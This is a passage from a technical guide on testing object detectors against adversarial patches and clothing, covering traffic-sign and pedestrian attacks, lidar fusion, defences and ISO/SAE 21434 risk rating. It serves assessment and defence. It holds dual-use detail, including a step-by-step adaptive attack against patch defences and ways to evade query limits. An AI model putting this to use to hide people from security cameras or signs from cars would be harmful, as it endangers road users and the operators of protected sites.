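| RP2, YOLOv2 | 71% / 88% | 0% at 25 mph | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 53% / 70% | 0% at 25 and 30 mph | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 41% / 62% | 0% at all three speeds | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30, 100% at 35 |

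The 10% comes from a smoother version of the pattern. In the last row, increasing the share of missed frames by 21 percentage points raised violations at 35 mph from none to all ten runs. The table omits speeds at which the car sometimes drove past an unaltered sign, but an earlier table in the paper lists no such violations at any speed.

The finding that older attacks cause no violations also depends on how hard the car can brake. When the researchers limited deceleration to 3.4 m/s², the original FTE attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 20% of runs at 35 mph with the tracker settings from Baidu's Apollo driving software, and in 50% with the settings from Autoware, another driving program. At that deceleration the car needs 36 metres to stop, and at that distance the attack hid the sign in every frame. The finding also does not hold for pedestrians. With digitally added patterns, the original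 adversarial T-shirt led to simulated collisions in 47% of runs across three detectors, and a redesigned one in 82%.

All of these attacks were white-box. The simulation also deleted detections independently within each distance band, so it couldn't reproduce the long runs of misses that a real pattern might cause.

### Commercial cars that store a sign

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system on the road. To see whether such results hold for other cars, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The study, by largely the same group as the simulation, appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025. The researchers don't say which car gave which result.

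The researchers computed three published hiding attacks on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and placed the printed signs on the roof of a car park. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, so there were five pairings of car and sign type. Testing each attack from each surrogate model on every pairing gave 30 combinations, and the researchers ran each one three times at 5 mph. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

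Twenty-eight combinations failed in every run and two succeeded in every run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successes involved the stop-sign function of the same car, and their patterns had transfer rates of only 18.9% and 46.1% in the original papers. Wang and colleagues argue that a few more runs would be unlikely to change the results. But at 95% confidence, three failures in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%, and three successes with a rate as low as 37%.

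The researchers also found that three of the cars store a sign once they have recognised it. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. The three cars still displayed the sign at the right point, whereas an ordinary tracker typically keeps an object for at most three seconds. An attack that hides a sign from these cars has to work throughout the approach, while one that makes a false sign appear has to work only once.

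Wang and colleagues turn this into two measures. They divide the approach into $m$ segments, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. If the attack hides the sign in segment $j$ with probability $h_j$, or creates a false sign there with probability $a_j$, then

$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{j=1}^{m}h_j,\qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-a_j).$$

If an attack has a 50% chance of success in each of five segments, hiding a sign succeeds in 3% of approaches and creating a false one in 97%. In outdoor measurements of white-box attacks, the average success rate of RP2 fell from 56.8% to 6.6% when measured with SysHA, and that of SIB, another hiding attack, fell from 87.1% to 45.1%. A version of SIB that creates false signs looked about a third as effective as the hiding version when measured by the share of frames, but its success rate under SysAA was 87.6%.

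These measures rest on two weak assumptions. One concerns how long a car needs to store a sign, which the researchers know only to be at most a second. A car travelling 30 metres at 25 mph has about 2.7 chances to store the sign if each takes one second, and about 54 if each takes 0.05 seconds. If an attack has a 50% chance of hiding the sign each time, its overall chance of success is 16% in the first case and practically zero in the second. Wang and colleagues average over this range of times.

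The other assumption is that the segments are independent, but the car tests suggest they are not. If the car that was fooled had ten independent chances to recognise the sign, a pattern with a 90% chance of hiding it each time would hide it for a whole approach 35% of the time, and for three approaches in a row only 4% of the time. Yet two patterns hid it in all three runs. They probably suppressed recognition at every distance, so multiplying the segments' separate probabilities underestimates the chance of missing the sign for a whole approach.

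Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed either, because the car that was fooled stores signs and every attack failed on the one car that doesn't. A tester can use the same show-and-hide procedure to check whether a car stores signs before choosing a measure.

### Lidar, radar and maps

A second sensor helps only if the software acts on its output. Suppose a pattern makes the camera miss a pedestrian in 60% of frames, while the lidar independently misses her in 5%. If the software accepts an object from either sensor, it misses her in 3% of frames. If it requires both to agree, it misses her in 62%, more than with the camera alone. A designer may still require agreement because it makes objects harder to fabricate. Some systems search the lidar data only where the camera has already found something, so when the camera misses a pedestrian, the system can miss her too, even if the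 lidar recorded her.

Other systems feed camera and lidar data into one neural network. *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection* (Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) tested a single object, with a computed shape and texture, placed on a car's roof. The car escaped detection more than half the time, both by models that handle the sensors separately and by models that learn from them together. The camera image contributed more to the attack than the lidar data. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) studies attacks on just one sensor of a combined model, which is the relevant test for an attacker who has only a printed patch.

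An attacker can also target the camera and lidar together. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) presents 3D-printed objects shaped so that neither sensor detects them. The attack succeeded in over 91% of tests based on recorded driving scenes. A real lidar on a vehicle missed a printed object in 107 of 108 frames. The physical test of both sensors together used a miniature set-up, and the attack succeeded 85 to 90% of the time at 20 positions. For radar, the survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes an object that combines smooth metal to deflect the signal, a colour patch for the camera and reflective material for the lidar. The printed objects are obstacles that an attacker makes and leaves in the road, so these results don't show that lidar would miss a pedestrian in a patterned shirt.

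A map can supply the information on a sign that the camera misses. Wang and colleagues used temporary signs that were on no map, and found no evidence in manuals or on manufacturers' websites that the brands they tested combine the camera with other sources. Testers of a system that does use a map should test it at both a mapped sign and a temporary one, such as a sign at roadworks.

### Closed-loop tests from 2026

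In a closed-loop test, the system's reaction changes what the camera records next. If the car slows down, its camera records more frames of the sign. A test can use a driving simulator without being closed-loop. Zhu and colleagues, for example, used the CARLA simulator only to produce pictures for the detector.

In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a car in the CARLA simulator by making pedestrians look like a stop sign. They hid an adversarial pattern in a picture of a red camellia and put the picture on T-shirts. Of the 27 driving programs they examined, only one reacted properly to real stop signs, so they used that one. Each result comes from ten runs.

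| What the T-shirts showed | One pedestrian, still or moving | Two standing still | Two moving with the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial camellia | 0 stops | 0 stops | 5 stops |
| Ordinary camellia | 0 stops | 0 stops | 3 stops |
| Nothing | 0 stops | 0 stops | 1 stop |

The pedestrians who kept pace with the car stayed in view for longer. The difference between five stops and none is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.03 by Fisher's exact test). The difference between five stops and three could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the adversarial pattern works better than an ordinary red flower.

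*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a defence, also reports tests of a simulated car without one. The car begins to stop after detecting a stop sign in three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. It stopped safely at unaltered signs at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With a patch made by Wang and colleagues' redesigned method, its performance worsened rapidly as speed increased. At 40 km/h it missed over half the stops, even when the researchers moved the patch's brightness 60% of the way towards that of its surroundings.

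Their outdoor test results were less alarming. The printed patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres, hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, and hid it in all frames between 8 and 4 metres. At 40 km/h and 20 frames a second, a car gets about 14 frames between 20 and 12 metres, enough to meet the three-frame rule with room to brake. The simulated rate of missed stops may therefore not hold on a real road.

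*Off the Rails* (2026) shows that an attack's success rate can be misleading even when the tested model drives the car. The paper tests attacks on planners that turn camera images directly into a path. On one recorded drive, a patch of random texture had a 100% success rate against one planner but didn't change the planner's collision rate.

### Measures for the whole system

The tester should choose a measure based on the harm identified at the start of the assessment, then record it with the attack, with a plain control, and with neither.

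| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Stopping margin | Distance between the stopped car and the line or person, negative if the car went too far |
| Violation or collision rate | Share of runs that end in a violation or collision, with the speed at impact |
| Time to alarm | Seconds from entering the marked zone to the alarm, with runs without an alarm counted separately |
| Share of encounters lost | Share of approaches or crossings in which the system never reacted in time |

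A collision rate counts every collision the same, so it can leave out large differences in impact speed. For example, a car travelling at 30 mph that needs 15 metres to stop will hit a pedestrian at about 17 mph if it starts braking 10 metres away from her, and at 30 mph if it never brakes.

The average time to alarm can also mislead. If the alarm sounds after 2 seconds in half the crossings and never in the rest, the average over the alarms is 2 seconds, although half the intruders got through. An alarm 17 seconds into a 20-second crossing may also leave the guard too little time to respond. The test should include guards on an ordinary shift who don't know when the test will happen, and record how long they take to decide and how often they dismiss a real intruder.

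*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) counts how many frames a failure lasts as a car approaches a patch, since the software may filter out brief failures. It samples one frame every half second. A camera running at 20 frames a second could record nine correct detections between two sampled failures, so a tester should use every frame.

### Simulation, test tracks and replayed video

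Replayed video contains real light, motion and camera noise, and a tester can run the same clip through many versions of the software. But the footage doesn't change in response to what the software does. If the software brakes two seconds earlier than the original driver did, the remaining frames show road that the car would not have reached yet. Replay can therefore show that a track disappears, as in the work by Jia and colleagues, but it can't show whether the car would crash as a result.

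A simulator lets the car react and allows hundreds of crashes without injury. Its weak points are the images and the model of the car. Wang and colleagues improved on the simulated images of the sign by replacing them with detection rates measured outdoors. A tester can go further by feeding in whole recorded sequences of detections and misses, matched to the car's distance from the sign. This preserves the correlation between frames, which is lost when detections are deleted at random. The tester should also vary the braking limit and tracker settings, since they changed the outcome in the 2023 simulations.

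Track tests give the strongest evidence about the particular car, but they usually consist of a few runs at low speed. A car takes 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 mph and less than 2 seconds at 35 mph, so the software has far fewer chances to recover from a miss, and a hiding attack that fails at 5 mph might succeed at 35 mph. The tester can use the simulator to find the speed and distance at which the result changes, then do the track runs under those conditions with a soft dummy in place of a person.

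The yard is simpler to test because its camera never moves and nothing the software does affects the picture. Replaying the recorded crossings at the original frame rate through the complete detection and alarm software should give the same alarms as a live test. The tester can reuse the 108 crossings from the clothing trials to see how a two-frame or five-frame rule would have performed, and run the same rules on recordings of a few weeks of ordinary nights to count the false alarms.

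## Testing whether a defence holds

A test of a defence needs an adaptive attack, which is one designed to beat the defence by an attacker who knows about it. Suppose the shirt from the clothing trials gets past the yard camera, and the vendor sends an update that finds adversarial patches and blanks them out. The tester repeats the crossings in the same shirt, and the alarm sounds every time. But an insider with a copy of the update can compute a new pattern that fools both the detector and the patch finder.

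### Cleaning the image and removing patches

Some defences change the image before the detector receives it. *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests an autoencoder, a small network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, losing some of the noise. The researchers trained it on clean photographs of vehicles and then added a computer-generated texture to 999 others. The texture lowered YOLOv5's mean average precision (mAP) from 0.289 to 0.164. Cleaning the images with the autoencoder raised it to 0.170, recovering about 5% of the loss. At an IoU threshold of 0.75, cleaning lowered the score slightly, probably because the rebuilt images had lost fine detail. The study did not test an attacker who knew about the autoencoder. It also gives no score for clean images passed through the autoencoder, although an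 operator would have to run every image through it.

Other defences look for the patch and remove it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, describe several of them. SAC (Segment and Complete) trains a network to mark the pixels of a patch, completes the marked shape and removes it. Jedi slides a window over the image and computes the entropy of the pixel values,

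$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log_2 p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the share of pixels in the window with the value $v$. A window of 64 identical pixels has an entropy of 0 bits, and one with 64 different values has 6. Computed patches are often busy, so Jedi treats areas of high entropy as suspect, completes their outline with an autoencoder and fills them in. PAD compares how much information neighbouring areas share and how they react to compression.

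All of these defences can mistake a patterned umbrella for an attack, so the clean test should include harmless clothing with busy patterns. The defences also take time to run. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured about 30 seconds per image for PAD. The yard camera would deliver 300 frames in that time.

### Patches computed without the defence

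Zheng and colleagues tested eleven defences against 94 kinds of patch. They computed the patches with full access to each detector's weights, a white-box setting that they call the worst case. But they did not account for the defences when computing the patches in their main comparison, so that comparison does not test the defences against adaptive attacks.

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested some of the same defences with patches computed to defeat them. The table gives Faster R-CNN's average precision (AP) for "person", in percent. LGS weakens areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and NAPGuard uses a second detector to find patches.

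| Defence | Patches computed without the defence (Zheng and colleagues) | Patches computed against it (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 37.3 |
| LGS | 80.6 | 24.1 |
| SAC | 65.8 | 57.1 |
| Jedi | 68.1 | 64.4 |
| NAPGuard | 85.8 | 47.0 |

The left column averages many attacks and the right column uses one, so each figure should be compared with the top row of its own column. LGS added 34 points against patches designed without regard to it, but took away 13 against patches designed to defeat it. An operator would choose NAPGuard based on the left column and Jedi based on the right. However, Li and colleagues ran Jedi from separate Matlab code, so a tester should ask how the attack got a gradient through that code before relying on Jedi's score.

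Zheng and colleagues also found that how accurately a defence locates patches is a poor guide to how well it protects the detector. NAPGuard marked patches most accurately, but attackers had the lowest success rate against NutNet, which was only average at marking them. If a vendor claims to find 95% of patches, the operator therefore can't tell from that figure how many people the detector misses.

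### An adaptive test step by step

1. Describe the defence in full, including its thresholds and what the system does when it finds something. It might blank out an area, discard the frame or call the guard.
2. Give the attacker all of this, with the code and the weights. If the defence uses random numbers, the attacker should know how it draws them but not which ones come next.
3. Put the defence into the attack's objective.
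4. Find a substitute for every step that has no usable gradient.
5. Raise the budget until the attack succeeds, and report the budget it needed.
6. Test a type of attack that the developers didn't use to train or tune the defence.

For a defence $G$ that cleans the image, the objective in step 3 could be

$$\min_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[L^*\big(G(A(x,p,t))\big)+\mu\,R\big(A(x,p,t)\big)\big],$$

where $A(x,p,t)$ is the photograph with the transformed patch and $L^*$ the attack loss, as for printed patches. $R$ measures how strongly the defence suspects the patch, and $\mu$ is its weight. Against Jedi, for instance, $R$ could be the entropy of the patch, which would push the attack towards plainer patterns.

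Step 4 matters for patch removal because the yes-or-no decision to mask a pixel blocks the gradient, just as rounding does. The tester can use the real mask to compute the output and a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner describe this approach in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). If the defence is random, the tester averages the gradient over many runs of the defence. If neither method works, the tester can search for an attack using only the detector's scores, which requires no gradient.

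According to Zheng and colleagues, adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences, but defences that use complex or random models, or properties common to all patches, resist relatively well. Complexity and randomness also make gradients harder to compute. Resistance that comes from this difficulty may last only until somebody finds a better way to approximate the gradient, so the tester should try several approximations before crediting the defence.

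### A defence that failed when the patch grew

Feature norm clipping (FNC), published in 2021, relies on the observation that patches tend to produce unusually large features inside the network. It limits the length of each feature vector $f$ to a maximum $c$:

$$f'=f\cdot\min\!\Big(1,\frac{c}{\|f\|_2}\Big).$$

Zhang and colleagues tested FNC on Faster R-CNN with square patches whose sides were a fifth of the diagonal of the person's bounding box. Average precision for "person" was 37.3% without the defence and at least 53.0% with it, even for patches computed against FNC.

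They then made the patch's sides 1.5 times as long. On a person 60 pixels wide and 180 high, this widens the patch from 38 to 57 pixels, or from 13% to 30% of the box's area. Larger patches computed without FNC still left AP above 60%, but against a larger patch computed to defeat FNC, the protected detector did no better than the unprotected one. A tester who had skipped either the adaptive patch or the larger size would have passed the defence.

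Few intruders would carry a board that big, but clothes cover even more of the body. The FNC-protected detector had an AP of 89.1% when a rendered person's clothes had a random texture, and 0.9% when the texture was computed against FNC.

Zhang and colleagues also computed one texture against several defended models at once and had it made into a shirt and trousers. Two people wore the set and turned in circles in front of a camera. The undefended detector missed them in 96% of the images, and each of nine defended versions, including those using SAC, Jedi and FNC, missed them in more than 64%. Masking the pattern can't help much here, because a mask that covers all of it also covers most of the person. The researchers counted only boxes with scores above 0.5, so the yard detector, with its threshold of 0.40, might have found the wearers slightly more often.

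### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the detector itself. The developer attacks the training images, keeps the correct labels and trains on the result. In its full form, the training solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta,\theta,y)\Big].$$

The inner part represents the attacker and searches for the worst perturbation $\delta$ for the current weights $\theta$. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the effect of that perturbation. The finished detector runs as fast as before, but it may resist only the kinds of attack used in training.

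Winter and colleagues used a simpler version, in which they attacked the VOC2007 training photographs once and retrained YOLOv3 on the attacked photographs. The table gives mAP in percent at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The numbers after CAA and EBAD are the attack strengths.

| Retrained on | Clean | CAA, 30 | EBAD, 50 | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
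| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| EBAD, 50 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

Training on a mix of the two attacks gave the best overall result. The mixed detector came within about a point of each single-attack detector on the attack that detector was trained on, and beat both on CAA and Phantom Sponges, which were not used in training. Diluting the attacked images with clean ones reduced accuracy under attack far more than it improved accuracy on clean images. When only a quarter of the training images carried the CAA attack, mAP fell from 53.0% to 23.0% under OSFD and rose by about two points on clean images.

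Retraining on clean VOC2007 photographs alone raised mAP against EBAD at strength 10 from 22.0% to 48.7%, so the first row is the right control.

These results don't show how well the retrained detectors would resist an adaptive attacker. Winter and colleagues don't report recomputing the attacks on the new weights, and they probably didn't, because the detector trained on OSFD scored 73.5% on clean images and 73.9% on images attacked with CAA at strength 10. Changes computed for this detector should have lowered its score or, at worst, left it the same. The table therefore shows resistance to images made for the old detector, which is useful against an attacker who can't get access to the new one.

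### PBCAT, patches and clothing

PBCAT, a training method from Li and colleagues, combines two perturbations. It gives half of the objects a square patch at a random position, divides each patch into 64 parts, and alters the 32 parts where changes affect the loss most. These changes can be up to 64 colour steps. It also adds faint noise of up to 4 steps to the whole image. Training Faster R-CNN this way took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for training on the noise alone.

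The table gives the average precision (AP), in percent, for "person" on Faster R-CNN. Each attack was computed against the defence in its row. AdvTexture covers clothes with a repeating pattern, and AdvCaT covers them with a camouflage print. Both tests used a rendered person in front of real backgrounds.

| Defence | Clean photographs | Patch | Clean renderings | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
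| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 57.1 | 85.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 88.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Training on noise | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT did much better than the others on clothing, which was not used in its training, and lost less than a point on clean photographs. (Two other tables in the paper give 63.3 for AdvTexture instead of 60.2.) The noise in its training was essential, because a detector trained on patches alone did no better than an ordinary one against patches (35.4%) and hardly better against clothing (under 2% for both kinds).

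PBCAT's benefit varies a good deal between detectors. On FCOS, it raised AP against patches only from 53.9% to 58.0%. Li and colleagues emphasise that it beat training on noise by 28 points, but training on noise had made FCOS worse than no defence. On the transformer detector DN-DETR, PBCAT raised AP against patches from 2.4% to 56.3%, but AP against AdvTexture reached only 16.8%. They didn't test YOLO models because PBCAT needs an adversarially trained backbone, and none was available for YOLO.

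A less restricted texture might also do more damage. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a detector trained on noise of up to 4 steps fell to 6.0% when the attack could freely set every point on the clothes. In the table above, a detector trained on similar noise kept 30 to 40%. The two set-ups differ, but an assessor of PBCAT should ask for a result against the freer attack.

The physical evidence for PBCAT is four videos of people in adversarial clothes, supplied by the developers of AdvTexture and AdvCaT. The PBCAT detector found the wearers in most frames, but the clothes had not been designed to beat it. Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are enough because attacks usually weaken when printed. But Yuan and Zhang found that printed patches often worked better than digitally pasted ones beyond one metre.

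### Repeated rounds of attack and defence

An operator who retrains the detector has to expect new patches. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) simulated this over several rounds with YOLOv10 in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*. In each round, they computed a patch against the current detector and then trained the detector to resist it, so the attacker was always adaptive.

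Plain grey patches, used for comparison, lowered AP for "person" from 0.59 to 0.52. AP here is averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. In the simplest version, with one new patch per round, the computed patches lowered AP by a further 0.10 on average and 0.16 at most. Only about half of the people in the test images carried a patch, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

Later detectors did better on average but never fully matched the level reached with grey patches. When each round used three new patches and dropped the old ones, the retrained detector became less resistant to the previous round's patches. Keeping all the earlier patches in the training set prevented this. An operator who retrains a detector should therefore keep every old patch and test the new detector against all of them.

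Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough. This may underrate the method, because they trained on patches scaled to 75–90% of the shorter side of a person's box and tested at 50%. They also kept the training patches fixed, whereas the full form of adversarial training recomputes them as the weights change. Computing a new patch took only about three and a half hours on one graphics card, however, so an insider could make one against an updated detector the same day.

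### Checking one model against another

A consistency check runs two models on the same image and raises an alert if they disagree. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) pairs an object detector with an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. The check flags an image as attacked when its consistency score falls below a threshold. The score is twice the number of matching objects divided by the total number of objects from both models. On 1,000 driving scenes with changes of up to 16 colour steps, the best pairs reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 99.9%, meaning that a random clean image would score higher than a random attacked one 99.9% of the time. Models of similar design worked best together. The attack fooled both models, but in different ways.

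Chen and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker, who tried to fool both models and make their outputs agree. The average score was 0.91 on clean images, 0.34 when the attacker tried only to fool both models, and 0.52 when the attacker also aimed for agreement. When the attacker put the most weight on agreement, the AUC fell to 95%. Judging by the clean accuracy figures, this test appears to have used a different pair of models from the one reported to reach 99.9%, so the two percentages don't show how far the best pair's AUC would fall.

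An AUC of 95% may also be too low for continuous video. The yard camera records 36,000 frames an hour, so a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of clean frames would produce 360 false alerts an hour. The tester should first set the number of false alerts the guard can tolerate, then measure how many attacks the check catches at that limit.

The attacks in this study disrupted the whole scene, which is easier to notice than one missing person. If 20 objects are in view and a pattern hides one person from the detector alone, $C$ is 38/39, or 0.97. If it hides the person from both models, $C$ is 1. To catch the first case, the software would have to react to a single unmatched object, so ordinary mistakes would trigger it more often. In a road test, the researchers used a printed stop sign designed to fool only the detector. It fooled the detector at 20 and 25 metres but not the segmentation model,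 and the check logged the attack.

Software can also check whether a detection fits its context. A person who has walked ten metres into the yard can't vanish there, so a track that ends in the open should trigger an alert. This check fails if the pattern hides the person from the fence onwards, because there is no track to end. An attacker can also imitate context, as CAA does by relabelling neighbouring objects to make a false label plausible.

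### What a certified defence guarantees

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits can cause a particular error. The proof also covers adaptive attackers, so the assessor's main job is to check whether a real attacker could exceed those limits.

| | Median smoothing | DetectorGuard | ObjectSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The edges of a box stay within computed limits | The system detects a certified object or raises an alert | The system detects a certified object |
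| Covers | Any change with $\|\delta\|_2$ up to a set limit | Patches that hide objects | Patches that hide objects |
| Clean accuracy | Depends on how well the detector copes with noise | Falls by less than 1% | Falls by about 1% |
| Running time | One run per noisy copy | A second model beside the detector | One run per masked copy |

Chiang and colleagues applied median smoothing to detectors in *Detection as Regression* (2020). The software makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs the detector on all of them and takes the median position of each edge of the box. If the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the attacker's change has a length $\|\delta\|_2$ of at most $\varepsilon$, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the original positions:

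$$\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\varepsilon=\sigma$, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. Suppose they allow each edge of a box 60 pixels wide and 180 high to move by 8 pixels. The worst result is a box of 44 by 164 pixels, whose IoU with the original is 0.67. No change within the limit can then push the overlap below 0.5. The software estimates the percentiles from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence.

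The guarantee covers only small changes. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is about 64 on the 0 to 255 colour scale. Changing every value of a 640 by 640 colour image by a single step gives a $\|\delta\|_2$ of 1,109, about 17 times the limit. A printed patch exceeds it even more easily. Running the detector on 1,000 noisy copies at 5 milliseconds each would also take five seconds per frame, and the time available in the yard is a tenth of a second.

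*DetectorGuard* (2021) adapts a robust image classifier to predict where objects are and compares the result with the detector's boxes. If the classifier finds an object that no box covers, the system raises an alert. The guarantee is useful only if somebody responds to the alert. In the yard, the alert would have to sound the siren or call the guard, and an intruder might try to trigger so many alerts that the guard stops responding.

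*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, 2022) avoids the need for an alert by masking large parts of the image. If a vertical line lies to the left of the patch, covering everything to the line's right removes the whole patch, whatever its shape or size. The software tries many lines, covers each side in turn and collects the objects that the detector finds in what remains. With 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines, the detector would need to run 120 times, which would take 0.6 seconds at 5 milliseconds per run. Xiang reports that the share of objects with a guarantee was 10 to 40 percentage points higher than in earlier work.

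That share depends on the patches the assessor allows for. ObjectSeeker doesn't need to know the patch size when it runs, but the proof has to cover every permitted patch at every permitted position. If the patch is on the intruder's chest, the detector may have to recognise her from her head and shoulders alone. If the pattern covers all her clothes, hardly any of her remains after masking, and a certificate for a small patch doesn't apply. The proofs for DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker also cover only attacks that hide objects, not those that fabricate them.

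### Query limits, second sensors and guards

Measures outside the detector may protect the yard better than any of these defences. A limit of 100 queries per account would stop most attempts at the patch attack by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, but an attacker with eleven accounts could make 1,100 queries, slightly more than the median the attack needed on YOLOv5. The tester should therefore run the attack from several accounts and note whether the service links them. A query limit does not protect against a pattern computed on a surrogate model or a stolen copy of the detector.

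If the scores are removed from the output, attackers must use label-only searches, which are much slower. Rounding the scores lightly is not enough, since it didn't hinder model extraction.

The evidence that adding a second sensor helps is mixed, since the roof object by Abdelfattah and colleagues often hid a car from both camera and lidar. A contact sensor on the yard's fence complements the camera better because no pattern on a shirt affects it. If the shirt defeats the camera in 75% of crossings, the fence sensor misses 10% of climbers, and these failures are independent, both fail in 7.5% of attempts. The failures aren't independent if the intruder comes through the gate with a stolen pass, or if the guard switches the fence sensor off on windy nights. The tester should try routes that avoid the fence sensor as well as those that cross it.

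Human review works well against false alarms, since a guard can see that the reported person isn't there. It does little against a vanishing attack if the guard looks only at pictures that triggered an alarm. One remedy is to show the guard a still from the camera every 30 seconds. A 20-second crossing would appear in a still two times out of three. If the guard recognised the intruder in 80% of those stills, the review would catch 53% of the crossings that the detector missed. But the guard would see 120 pictures an hour, nearly all of an empty yard, so the 80% has to be measured late in a real shift.

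## Rating the risk and reporting the result

A test may show that the yard camera fails to detect a person wearing a patterned shirt in three crossings out of four. The operator also has to weigh the potential harm and what an attacker would need to carry out the attack before deciding whether a fence sensor is justified. Carmakers use threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), a method from the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434. The standard covers road vehicles, but the method's steps also suit a fixed camera.

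### From impact and feasibility to a risk value

In the process that Breier and Hou (2026) describe in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, the assessor lists what needs protection and rates the possible damage, called the impact, as negligible, moderate, major or severe. The assessor then works out which attack paths could cause this damage and rates the feasibility of each from very low to high. Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5. If several paths lead to the same harm, the standard's example uses the most feasible one. The organisation then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk.

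The standard doesn't prescribe a way to rate feasibility. Its most detailed example adds up points for five factors, with more points for a harder attack:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
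| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. A major impact with high feasibility gives a risk value of 4, as in a worked example in *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020). This value falls by one for each step down in feasibility.

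A simpler example in the standard rates feasibility only by the attacker's route. It rates every attack that needs physical access as very low, so a film stuck on the lens would get the lowest rating even if it blinded the detector in every trial. Breier and Hou show that a third example, based on a common scoring system for software flaws, has the same limitation. They studied attacks on electronics, but the limitation comes from the scoring rules, so it applies to any attack path rated as physical.

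Ratings of the same kind of attack can therefore differ widely. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) considers a sticker on a vehicle that makes another car's perception software detect an empty road. It rates the impact as high, the feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close, and the risk as high. An assessor who classed the sticker as a physical attack and used the simpler method would rate its feasibility as very low. Neither rating uses a measured success rate.

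### The insider and the visitor

The table rates two of the people who might want to cross the yard. All the scores and test results are illustrative. The impact is major for both, assuming a theft from the store would be costly but not ruinous.

| | Insider with the weights | Visitor with a printed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a month (4) | Up to a week (1) |
| Expertise | Expert (6) | Proficient (3) |
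| Knowledge of the item | Confidential (7) | Public (0) |
| Window of opportunity | Easy (1) | Moderate (4) |
| Equipment | Standard (0) | Standard (0) |
| Total and feasibility | 18, medium | 8, high |
| Risk value | 3 | 4 |
| Crossings without an alarm | 27 of 36 (75%) | 4 of 36 (11%) |
| 95% interval | 59–86% | 4–25% |

The visitor gets the higher risk value even though their shirt fails in eight of nine crossings. The points measure what an attempt requires, and none of the five factors is based on how often it works. This matters less if the attacker can retry freely, because a low success rate then mainly makes the attack take longer. In the yard, a failed attempt sets off the siren, so the assessor should give the success rate next to the risk value.

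Whether the visitor really is the greater risk depends on how many people try. If insiders make $\lambda_I$ attempts a year with success rate $p_I$, and visitors make $\lambda_V$ with success rate $p_V$, visitors cause more undetected entries when

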